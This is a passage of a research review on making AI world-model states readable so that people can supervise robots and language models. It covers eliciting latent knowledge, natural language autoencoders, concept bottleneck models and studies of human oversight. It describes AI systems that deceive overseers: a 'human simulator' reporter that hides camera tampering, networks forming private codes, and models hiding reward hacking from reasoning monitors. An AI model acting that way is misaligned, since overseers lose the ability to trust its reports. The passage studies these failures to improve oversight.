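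A learned concept may also be only a rough copy. After their lessons, the grandmasters still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves, and they may have chosen some of the correct moves for different reasons. The vector v may also be a simplification, because the method assumes that each concept is a single direction in the network's activations. A rough copy can still help a chess player, who only has to play better than before, but it is riskier for someone supervising a robot. If the owner learns to recognise most of the stacks of plates that the robot expects to slide, they may stop checking the others.

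## Whether a readable description is a true one

A description of a robot's state can be clear and plausible but still wrong. The mistake does little harm if the owner can check the description, for instance by looking at the vase. But descriptions are most useful when people can't see what is happening, which is also when nobody can check them.

### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave this problem its best-known form. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

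In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes camera images and a planned sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good. Some plans will look good only because they tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. To forecast such a video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its state. The designers add a second output, the reporter, which uses that state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

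Two very different reporters would get every training question right:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor's state represents and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when a plan fools people. If a convincing fake replaces the diamond and someone asks whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

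More feedback of the same kind does not help, because each new label is another human judgment about a video, and the human simulator predicts those perfectly. More feedback can even make matters worse when people make mistakes. If they mislabel 100 of 10,000 training videos, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels and the direct translator only 9,900, so training favours the human simulator.

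Of the translators built for robots, FOREWARN is more exposed to this problem than Somniloquy. FOREWARN learned from descriptions by people who knew what had happened in the recordings, so it could have learned to describe what a person would notice. Somniloquy's narrator instead used the simulator's true states, which can include facts no camera shows.

### Proposed remedies

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they reject a proposal if they can describe one plausible case where it fails. The first three proposals below improve the training data. The other five add a penalty meant to be larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator.

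| Proposal | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool observers and then supplies the labels | The operator knows about tricks that observers miss | The reporter can simulate an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of, but the AI may use one that nobody could |
| AI assistants teach people more about the world | People can then label harder cases | Discovering and explaining the knowledge may take far more computation than training the predictor did |
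| People adopt whichever model of the world predicts best | They would know what the predictor knows | The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |
| Penalise complexity | The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human beliefs | If the predictor is large and strange enough, translating it is more complex still |
| Penalise computation | Looking up an answer should be quicker than imitating a person's reasoning | Looking things up in a huge model may be slow, and the human reasoning in the training cases may be easy |
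| Penalise using the last steps of the predictor's computation | The human simulator needs the finished video | Once a robber has hacked the camera, it is already clear that people will be fooled |
| Penalise reporters that work with many predictors | A translation should fit only one predictor | The human simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers for all others |
| Penalise inconsistent answers across cases | Reporting only the tampering that people could notice may leave a suspicious pattern | A reporter may learn to tell consistent false stories with less effort than translating |

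A counterexample shows only how a method could fail. Christiano and colleagues thought the penalty on computation might still work with cleverly chosen training data, especially if combined with consistency checks. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. He and his colleagues counted only clear errors about plain facts, so a solution would not settle vague questions, such as whether a glass is "near" the edge of a table.

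### Identifying a state without describing it

Natural language autoencoders seem to avoid the problem because their main reward depends on whether a second network can rebuild the state from the description, not on human judgments. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a high reward shows only that the description identifies the state, not that it is accurate.

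Suppose a description reads, "This state occurs with words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately', and the model is deciding to soften bad news." The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the vector from the first half alone. If someone changes the second half to "the model is estimating the reader's social class", the score changes only to the extent that the new words change the rebuilt vector, whether or not the claim is true.

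Researchers can test the claim with an intervention. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which a language model was asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", as expected if the labels were right.

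Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answered this criticism by editing their descriptions. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, and then changed the state to match, the model's choices changed. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words are connected to something that affects the choice. But that something could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards a certain output, and all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

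*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proved a related result. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "full" and "empty" in every description of a glass, and the reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the state. Every score stays the same, but a person reading the descriptions is wrong about every glass. The same ambiguity arose with the cart whose position and velocity a model stored as p and q. No reconstruction score can therefore guarantee that the words have their usual meaning.

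Denamganaï also measured how much a reader can learn about a conversation from the descriptions. A language model wrote one true account of each conversation and several false ones that differed in one or two details. Another model then tried to pick out the true account. On a scale where 0% is the result with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% is perfect, it scored 92–100% when it read the conversation. When it read the autoencoder's descriptions instead, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. Yet the same descriptions were good evidence of which conversation they belonged to, with scores of 58–74% for Qwen. Šekrst and Geld would expect this pattern.

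### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the reconstruction depends on each individual claim. For a claim c in a description z, the measure is

Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed to a false alternative or the like),

where r is the reconstruction score, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. If the reconstructor relies on a claim, changing it should lower the score.

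Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions had an average score of 0.84. Flipping a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases, and by more than 0.02 in 4.2%. Paraphrasing a whole description left the score at 0.75, while masking its content words cut it to 0.04. The score evidently depends on a description's general topic and hardly at all on its details.

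The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a check, it detected only 28% of topics that the state was known to contain. A claim can also be true without affecting the score. However, a probe recovered specific facts from the states only about a third as well as the general topic, so many of the details were probably not in the states for the verbalizer to report.

Dingeto found a different failure in small models trained on artificial stories, where every fact was known. In one story, Mia carried a compass in a forest. The verbalizer wrote that she carried a mirror at a market, and the reconstruction score was 0.94. Changing either false word lowered the score, so the reconstructor relied on both. The two networks had developed a private code. A separately trained reconstructor relied far less on such words. These codes appeared in all five runs with standard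 training.

The evidence for private codes in released autoencoders is weaker. Denamganaï found signs of one in Gemma's autoencoder but not in Qwen's, and the possible code in Gemma's did not explain why the descriptions failed to separate true accounts from false ones.

### Training a better verbalizer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of false claims stayed about the same during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They suspected that the reward was too crude.

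Suppose a state can point up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the average of left and right is zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the description gets no reward. Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state and rewards the description for helping to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either "right" or "up", the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to choose "right".

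The table compares standard training with Flow-NLA. A claim counts as unsupported if the text the model had read contradicts it or does not back it up. The last column shows how well another model could predict from the description whether the original model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Model | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per description | Predicting behaviour (F1) |
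|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 74.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 82.4 → 84.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 73.6 → 69.6 |

This is a clear improvement, but most claims are still unsupported. The new reward also has no term for whether descriptions are true, and Lek and colleagues do not claim that it guarantees faithful ones.

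*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents AVPO, a method that splits the work between two models. The first tries to rebuild the original text from a single state. The second answers questions using only the rebuilt text, so people can see what its answers are based on. The researchers trained the first model to produce reconstructions that led to correct answers and kept the right names and numbers. With a small model reading the states of Llama-3.1-8B, this training raised the overall score from 0.389 to 0.624 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier method. The same language model supplied the training rewards and graded these results, which may have favoured AVPO.

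A separate test used short summaries of patient notes and a different judge. AVPO invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, compared with 87–99% for earlier methods. But the rate was already 6% before preference training, so the improvement over earlier methods comes from rebuilding the text, which allows the model to leave a name out. AVPO gave the correct name only 3% of the time. Preference training also reduced its accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, no better than answering without any information about the patient.

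Rewarding true claims directly has a similar side effect. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used a language model to check each description against the text and rewarded the verbalizer for accuracy. Rewarding accuracy throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a text about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary verbalizer wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the one rewarded for accuracy wrote of a "likely university setting". Using the reward only in a short final phase of training made claims substantially more accurate with little loss of detail.

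All these methods test whether a description is true by comparing it with a text. This is a reasonable way to find invented details, but a description could repeat the text perfectly and still be wrong about how the model represents it.

### RECAP: training the model itself

Dingeto's alternative to a better verbalizer, RECAP, changes the model under study so that its states contain chosen facts in a form that is easy to read. It adds small linear predictors, called heads, to one of the model's layers during training. The full loss is

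L = L_model + w · L_heads,

where L_model is the model's usual loss, L_heads measures how badly the heads predict the chosen facts, and w sets how much this matters. The correct answers come from outside the model. In the artificial stories they are facts such as Mia's location, and in ordinary text they record which of a set of common words have recently appeared.

In the stories, RECAP made every chosen fact readable and barely worsened the models' predictions. New verbalizers trained on these models stated the chosen facts correctly nearly every time, and no private codes appeared in any of the five runs. The verbalizers still made up what Mia would do next, which the state could not contain because the story had not reached that point.

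Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 64 chosen words. The next table compares it with a copy that had the same extra training without the heads. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a true case above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| New probe detects the chosen words (AUC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
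| Words stated by a new verbalizer that are true | 6% | 44% |
| Words present in the text that the verbalizer states | 7% | 29% |
| Probe separates the verbalizer's true and false claims (AUC) | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| The same kind of check, after an adversary picks the false words (AUC) | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| The same kind of check, for random false words outside the chosen set (AUC) | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The adversary replaced a true word in a description with whichever false word kept the reconstruction score highest. This removed about 87% of the drop in score that a random false word would cause, so the score was almost useless for detecting the false word. The probe still detected the false word because it used the state, which the adversary could not edit.

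The probes in the table were new ones, not the heads used in training, so the improvement cannot come from a format that only the model and those heads could use. The new probes were needed. In an early version with 512 words, the heads achieved a low loss by nearly always predicting "absent", and a new probe showed that nothing had become easier to read. Giving present and absent words equal weight fixed this. The last row of the table shows that the benefit was limited to the chosen words.

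With 512 words, the model gave the correct next word about 13–18% less probability than before, on average. With 64, the drop was too small to distinguish from zero.

Dingeto also tried training only the verbalizer, by rewarding it for claims that the reconstruction depended on. Two versions of this reward improved the score they were trained on, but results on the claim-flipping test showed no real change. On Pythia, rewarding the verbalizer for true statements did not close the gap between what it said and what a probe could read. For facts that designers can list in advance, these results favour training the model over training the verbalizer. However, the comparison is imperfect because the claim-flipping test used Qwen2.5-7B, a much larger model than Pythia. Flow-NLA and the short accuracy phase also show that verbalizers can improve without changing the model.

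RECAP could help with a weakness of Somniloquy, whose designers couldn't tell whether a wrong translation came from the world model or the translator. If a probe finds "mug" in the predicted state but the translation mentions a plate, the error probably came from the translator. But designers would have to include the mug beforehand in the list of things to look for, as they do with an ordinary probe or a rule-based narrator.

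The benefit also fades if training continues without the heads. When Dingeto removed them, most of the gain disappeared within 250 training steps, though applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved much of it. A robot that keeps learning in its owner's home would therefore need continued supervision.

Finally, RECAP shows what a state stores, not what the model uses. Replacing the states that held the chosen words barely changed Pythia's behaviour.

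### Pressure on written reasoning

Training can also make readable text less honest. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check this text for signs of cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in how the answers are scored. Dingeto cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model for what such a monitor found led to hidden cheating instead of honesty.

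Written reasoning is part of the model's output, unlike a latent state, which the model computes with whether or not anyone reads it. The model reads its reasoning as it continues, so the text can affect the answer, but it can also omit things that affect the answer. Šekrst and Geld point to experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors and the answer often stayed the same. Denamganaï notes that a verbalizer is a separate model that writes its description afterwards, and its description never influences what the original model does.

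Penalising a verbalizer's descriptions of a frozen model can therefore make the descriptions less accurate, but it cannot teach the model to hide anything. A model could learn to hide things if training also changes its states. Suppose designers penalise a robot whenever a probe reads "the vase is about to break". The robot might learn to avoid the vase, or to represent the danger in a way the probe misses. RECAP and Somniloquy use a safer kind of training because they reward states for matching the facts, including unwelcome ones.

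### An experiment that would settle the question

Some tests already come close to what is needed. Bazzani and Mossing asked the model Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own states than when it read the essays, so the descriptions conveyed something it could not otherwise report. However, the larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen when given only the essays, so another reader could have guessed the answer from the text.

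Working out why a model gave a particular answer is harder. Denamganaï put a hint in a question and ran the model again without it to find out whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the state, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test and found that neither longer training nor their improvements to the verbalizer helped. They suspect that the states hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe suggests that the states hold at least some of this information and that the verbalizers' descriptions leave it out.

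A decisive experiment with a robot could use a simulated kitchen in which some glasses have cracks too fine for the camera to show. The robot can feel a crack when it grips the glass, and a cracked glass breaks if the robot puts it down hard. The simulator assigns the cracks at random, so nobody can guess from the scene which glasses are cracked.

1. The researchers train the world model and confirm that it predicts different outcomes for cracked and intact glasses. Its states must then contain the difference.
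2. They train a translator only on glasses whose condition people can see, and test it on the hidden cracks. A direct translator would report them, while a human simulator would call those glasses intact.
3. They give a second system the same images and training descriptions but no access to the states. If it does as well as the translator, the translator may only be guessing.
4. They change the part of the state that represents the crack, and check whether both the description and the robot's handling of the glass change.
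5. They edit the description from "cracked" to "intact", convert the edit into a change to the state, and check whether the robot now puts the glass down less gently. Šekrst and Geld propose this kind of test for language models.

A translator that passed all five steps would be describing information the robot has and uses, at least about cracks. To test whether this holds beyond cracks, other researchers should choose more hidden facts after the translator is trained, so that its designers cannot prepare it for them.

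## What readable states cost and whether they help people

RECAP made chosen facts easy to read, but a long list of them made the model worse at predicting text. A similar loss might be worth accepting in a robot if the loss is small enough and if people who read the robot's states supervise the robot better.

### Deciding from named concepts alone

The strictest readable design is the concept bottleneck model. One network, g, turns the observation x into a list of named concepts, and a second function, f, called the head, chooses the action from those concepts alone:

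action = f(g(x)).

The head is often a simple weighted sum, so people can see how much each concept counts. They can also correct a concept and see how the decision changes.

How much performance an agent loses depends on which concepts are on its list. Suppose a robot carrying a glass should move fast only if the door is open and the glass is empty. The door is open half the time, and the glass is full half the time, independently of the door. With the concepts "door open" and "glass full", the robot can always choose the right speed. Without "glass full", it can still correctly move slowly when the door is closed, but when the door is open it has to guess and will be wrong half the time. It then chooses correctly in 75% of cases, and more training with the same list can't improve that.

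Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measured this kind of loss on five datasets. They trained heads on the true values of the concepts, so errors in recognizing concepts could not affect accuracy. Accuracy was practically 100% with the full lists of concepts, but 66–84% after they removed a large share of them.

### Information in the decimals

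A network can avoid the loss by storing the missing information in the concepts that remain. Suppose the unit named "door open" outputs 0.71 when the door is open and the glass is empty, 0.62 when the door is open and the glass is full, and almost 0 when the door is closed. Rounding the output to 0 or 1 always gives the correct state of the door. But the unrounded output also depends on whether the glass is full, so a head that chooses "fast" only above 0.65 always gets the speed right too.

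This is leakage, and it can make an accurate correction harmful. If the owner changes 0.62 to 1 because the door is certainly open, the robot speeds up while carrying a full glass.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the learned concept ĉ with the true concept c:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

Here y is the right decision, H(y) is the uncertainty about it, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. In the example, the true state of the door removes 38% of the uncertainty about the right speed. The leaky unit removes all of it, so its score is about 0.6. A related score measures how much more two learned concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do.

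Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. On images of three-dimensional shapes, two models got nearly every concept and answer right. When the researchers replaced every concept value with the true one, one model stayed perfect, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The models differed only in how much weight the concepts had in training. More weight reduced leakage, though never to zero. Leakage was also higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when concepts were missing from the list, and in 7 of 9 when the head was too simple for the task.

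A low leakage score is not enough either, because a model can get one without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, and the one with almost no leakage predicts its answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts contain almost no extra information because the decision does not depend on them.

### Rounded concepts and unnamed units

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) found that this lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points on three image datasets.

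Park's own model also passes on only zeros and ones, but it accounts for which concepts tend to occur together. It assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden classes, and that the concepts are independent within a class. Suppose half of the rooms a robot enters are set up for a party, and that guests and full glasses are each 90% likely in those rooms and 10% likely in the others. If someone tells the robot that there are guests, the chance of a party rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance of a full glass rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Correcting one concept therefore improves the model's estimates of the others too. On pictures of 200 bird species, this model was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 67.5% for an ordinary bottleneck with unrounded values.

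Park tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer matched the pictures. A model that decides by what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing. With 100 possible answers, both Park's model and an ordinary rounded one were right 1% of the time, as expected. But a model that used continuous concept scores from an image-and-text network, instead of human labels, was still right 65% of the time, about as often as with the proper labels, so the names of its concepts evidently had little to do with its success. In another test, correcting 50 of this model's concepts lowered its accuracy from 87% to 78%.

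Rounding cannot make up for a concept that is missing from the list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete, so some extra information has to get through. With only 22 concepts for the bird pictures, a model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time, while a model with 500 additional unnamed units was right 73.3% of the time.

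Models of this kind often ignore corrections, because the head can get everything it needs from the unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga counters this by adding another loss to training,

L_int = −log p(right answer | named units set to their true values, unnamed units unchanged).

The head then learns to use each named unit for the concept it is named after. With this loss, correcting concepts did improve the model's answers. On average, 4.3 of the five units that counted most towards each species were the same as in the model without unnamed units, compared with 2.0 when the loss was not used.

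When a concept list is incomplete and nobody can supply the missing concepts, Parisini and colleagues instead consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based model. They warn that unnamed units can determine most of the decision. A robot's owner has reason to take both arguments seriously. In the bird task, about 26 percentage points of accuracy came from numbers that nobody can read, and a robot might use such numbers to represent a vase about to fall. But separate unnamed units are still safer than leaky decimals, because the owner can see that the named concepts are not the whole state.

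### Choosing the concepts an agent needs

Designers can also try to choose a better list of concepts. The algorithm by Raman and colleagues treats a set of concepts as a state abstraction that merges all states with the same concept values. The bound on the agent's lost value grows with the largest difference in expected total reward (Q) between merged states, so the algorithm selects concepts to keep that difference small.

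1. Train an ordinary agent without concepts and estimate Q for the states it visits.
2. For each pair of states, calculate D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.
3. Choose at most k concepts so that the sum of D over all pairs they fail to separate is as small as possible. The concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the agent would act differently.
4. Train one network to recognise the chosen concepts and another to act on them.

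Raman and colleagues proved that the third step finds the smallest possible ε for k concepts if it separates pairs strictly in order of D, starting with the largest. This stricter version worked less well in practice, so they didn't use it in their experiments, and the concepts chosen there may not give the smallest ε. The bound on lost value still applies to whatever ε those concepts produce.

Raman and colleagues tested the algorithm on five tasks, letting it choose a quarter of the candidate concepts each time. When the agent knew the true value of every concept, the algorithm beat three simpler selection rules on four tasks, by margins from 5% in the Atari game Boxing to 159% in balancing a pole. It did badly in Pong, but was among the best methods there too when a network had to recognise the concepts from images. The researchers think this is because the chosen concepts made better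 use of uncertainty. Leakage could also explain the improvement, because the network passed on unrounded numbers.

Balancing a pole involves continuous quantities, but each concept describes only which side of a fixed threshold a quantity is on, such as whether a velocity is below −1. Agents with two concepts never scored above 38 out of 100. With three concepts, each recognised correctly 95% of the time, they scored 77. At the same accuracy, agents scored 93 in a grid world with a key and a door, where there are no small differences in position and speed.

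These experiments also weaken an earlier piece of evidence for shared concepts. The algorithm recovered the concepts that people had picked by hand for the bird pictures, but so did a rule that picked the concepts that varied most between pictures. The match therefore doesn't show that people choose concepts by their relevance to decisions.

### Agents with and without named concepts

Few studies compare readable agents with unrestricted ones. In *Prism* (2026), agents that play Go have to assign each position to one of a fixed set of concepts before they choose a move, and this did not measurably hurt their play. They won every game against GnuGo, a traditional Go program. When the researchers replaced the agents' moves with random ones in the 15% of positions where concept C16 was active, the agents won only 52% of their games. A short list of concepts can therefore be enough for strong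 play. But the concepts have numbers instead of names, so someone would still have to work out what C16 means.

In *Interpretable by Design*, Zakershahrak (2025) trained agents in small grid worlds to answer questions, such as which squares they could reach in a given number of moves. Compared with an agent trained only to act, one trained both to act and to answer earned a lower average return (0.82 versus 0.89), but its predicted set of reachable squares overlapped more with the true set (97% versus 72%). The loss in return was modest and the answers were much better, though the evidence comes from one small study in a world without randomness. Somniloquy's language training, by comparison, made no significant difference to rewards in Crafter.

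Named concepts can also improve performance when they supply information an agent lacks. A robot that has to press a button three times may see the same scene after the first press and the third. *ECoMEM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a robot policy a memory of named facts, such as how many presses it has completed or which container an object is in. Written rules update these facts from the camera images and the robot's own movements, and the policy learns how to use them. Across 16 tasks that require memory, the robot succeeded 82.4% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the best other policy and 90.5% for people. On two tasks with a real robot, it succeeded in 68 of 79 attempts, while the policy without a memory succeeded in 5 of 58.

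This is the most encouraging result for continuous control, but it doesn't measure how much a bottleneck hurts performance. The policy still receives the camera images, so it can act on things the named facts leave out. It also benefits from rules about what to remember, which the other policies lacked.

Some continuous tasks may not need complicated policies. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites work in which simple linear formulas controlled simulated bodies well. It also concludes that the best compromise between readability and performance depends on the task.

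To measure how much performance an agent loses when its state is made readable, researchers would have to train agents with the same data, network size and training time, and vary only the policy's input. One agent would get named concepts with rounded values, another would get the same concepts plus unnamed units, and a third would get the unrestricted state. The tasks should be hard even for the third agent, such as washing glasses with a robot hand, because a task that every agent solves would not show a difference. The researchers would also need to fix the list of concepts beforehand and repeat Park's test with shuffled labels, to avoid mistaking leakage for readability.

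### Finding out why an agent failed

The most direct evidence that people benefit comes from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), which showed people what an agent based on Dreamer would have needed to see to act correctly.

The researchers trained a second world model on the same recordings in reverse, so that it predicts what came before an action. If the agent walks past the milk instead of picking it up, the system starts from the state in which the agent has the milk, predicts the state before it, and turns that state into a picture. A person who compares the picture with the real scene may notice that the milk is in the wrong place.

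Seventy people without AI expertise watched the agent fail to make coffee in a game with invented recipes. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw pictures of what the agent expected. Each participant then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

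The people who saw the expected states were significantly better at finding the cause, and they reported more trust, more satisfaction and less mental effort. However, they knew that someone had tampered with the kitchen and only had to find out how. The researchers had also deliberately trained the agent in kitchens that never changed, which probably made its expectations unusually clear. The other group got no explanation, so the study does not show whether these pictures work better than a different explanation.

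### Catching a model's mistakes

A supervisor also has to notice when a system is wrong. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people and two classification tasks. In the first, 363 people each judged whether ten emails were fraudulent. A concept bottleneck model gave its own verdict on each email, based on six concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The model was wrong about two of the emails. Participants got no feedback on their answers.

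| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The email alone | 76% |
| The email and the model's verdict | 81% |
| The same, plus the model's concepts | 83% |
| The same, with the option of changing the concepts | 83% |

The three groups that had help from the model did not differ significantly. Most of the benefit came from the model's verdict, which was right 80% of the time. But on emails the model misjudged, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its verdict. This comparison matters more for supervision, although the difference only just reached statistical significance.

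The other 342 people had to tell two species of sparrow apart. Across both tasks, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to identify, and when people try changing them. A robot's owner could check "door open" much more easily than "cluttered".

People also change concepts to learn how a model works. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), nearly 75% of the changes laypeople made to accurate models were exploratory rather than corrections of errors. But to learn this way, people have to think of the right changes to try, which busy owners may not do.

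It is easier to supervise an AI that classifies emails than one that plans a robot's actions, where one mistake can affect every later step. An experiment in which grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves provides some evidence about people's ability to predict what an agent will do, but it had no control group.

### Trust and simulated people

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system, but the answers don't show whether that trust is justified. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compares rules, pictures and language as ways of explaining an optimisation system. All three raised trust, with no significant difference between them. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants who saw causal diagrams of game-playing agents gave high ratings to statements such as that they could anticipate the agents' next moves, but people can feel able to predict an agent and still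 predict it badly.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) reports that explaining a language model's plans did not significantly change how much participants trusted it. They trusted a traditional planning program much more than the language model, perhaps because they cared mainly about whether the plans were correct. The explanations' lack of effect may be a good sign, because people would supervise robots less well if an explanation made them trust a faulty robot as much as a sound one.

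In much of the research on corrections, a program stands in for the human. Raman and colleagues simulated a user who corrected a random half of the concepts without error. Park, Parisini and colleagues, and Espinosa Zarlenga also inserted the correct labels automatically. In a diagram, Laguna and colleagues describe the concept scores as "human-annotated", although the scores came from GPT-4o. The supervisor that reviewed plans in the language-guided world model was also a program. Such tests show what perfect corrections could achieve, but real people overlook errors and sometimes change a concept that was already right.

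### A trial with hidden faults

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) says the most pressing need for concept bottlenecks in reinforcement learning is studies with people. In a useful trial, people would approve or stop each plan made by a simulated household robot. Some plans would contain faults that the participants had not been told about, such as putting a hot pan on a plastic tray.

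One group would see only the robot's planned actions, and another would also read descriptions of the predicted states. A third would read equally fluent descriptions taken from similar plans for other rooms. If the third group caught as many faults as the second, the descriptions would be helping for some reason other than their content, perhaps by making people pay more attention.

A study should mainly measure how many faults people catch, how many good plans they stop, and how long they take, and should record trust separately. Existing studies already use parts of this design. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 participants predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation, and some explanations contain invented details. In *xSRL* (2024), people answer questions about both safe and unsafe agents.

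The trial would need about 215 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement like the one for misjudged emails, from 55% to 68%, if each person judged one faulty plan. Faults should be rare, as they would be in a home, because someone who has read fifty correct descriptions may only skim the next one. Some faults should involve things that the robot's states leave out, such as wet paint, because people who read a detailed description might be less likely to notice them than people who looked at the room without one.
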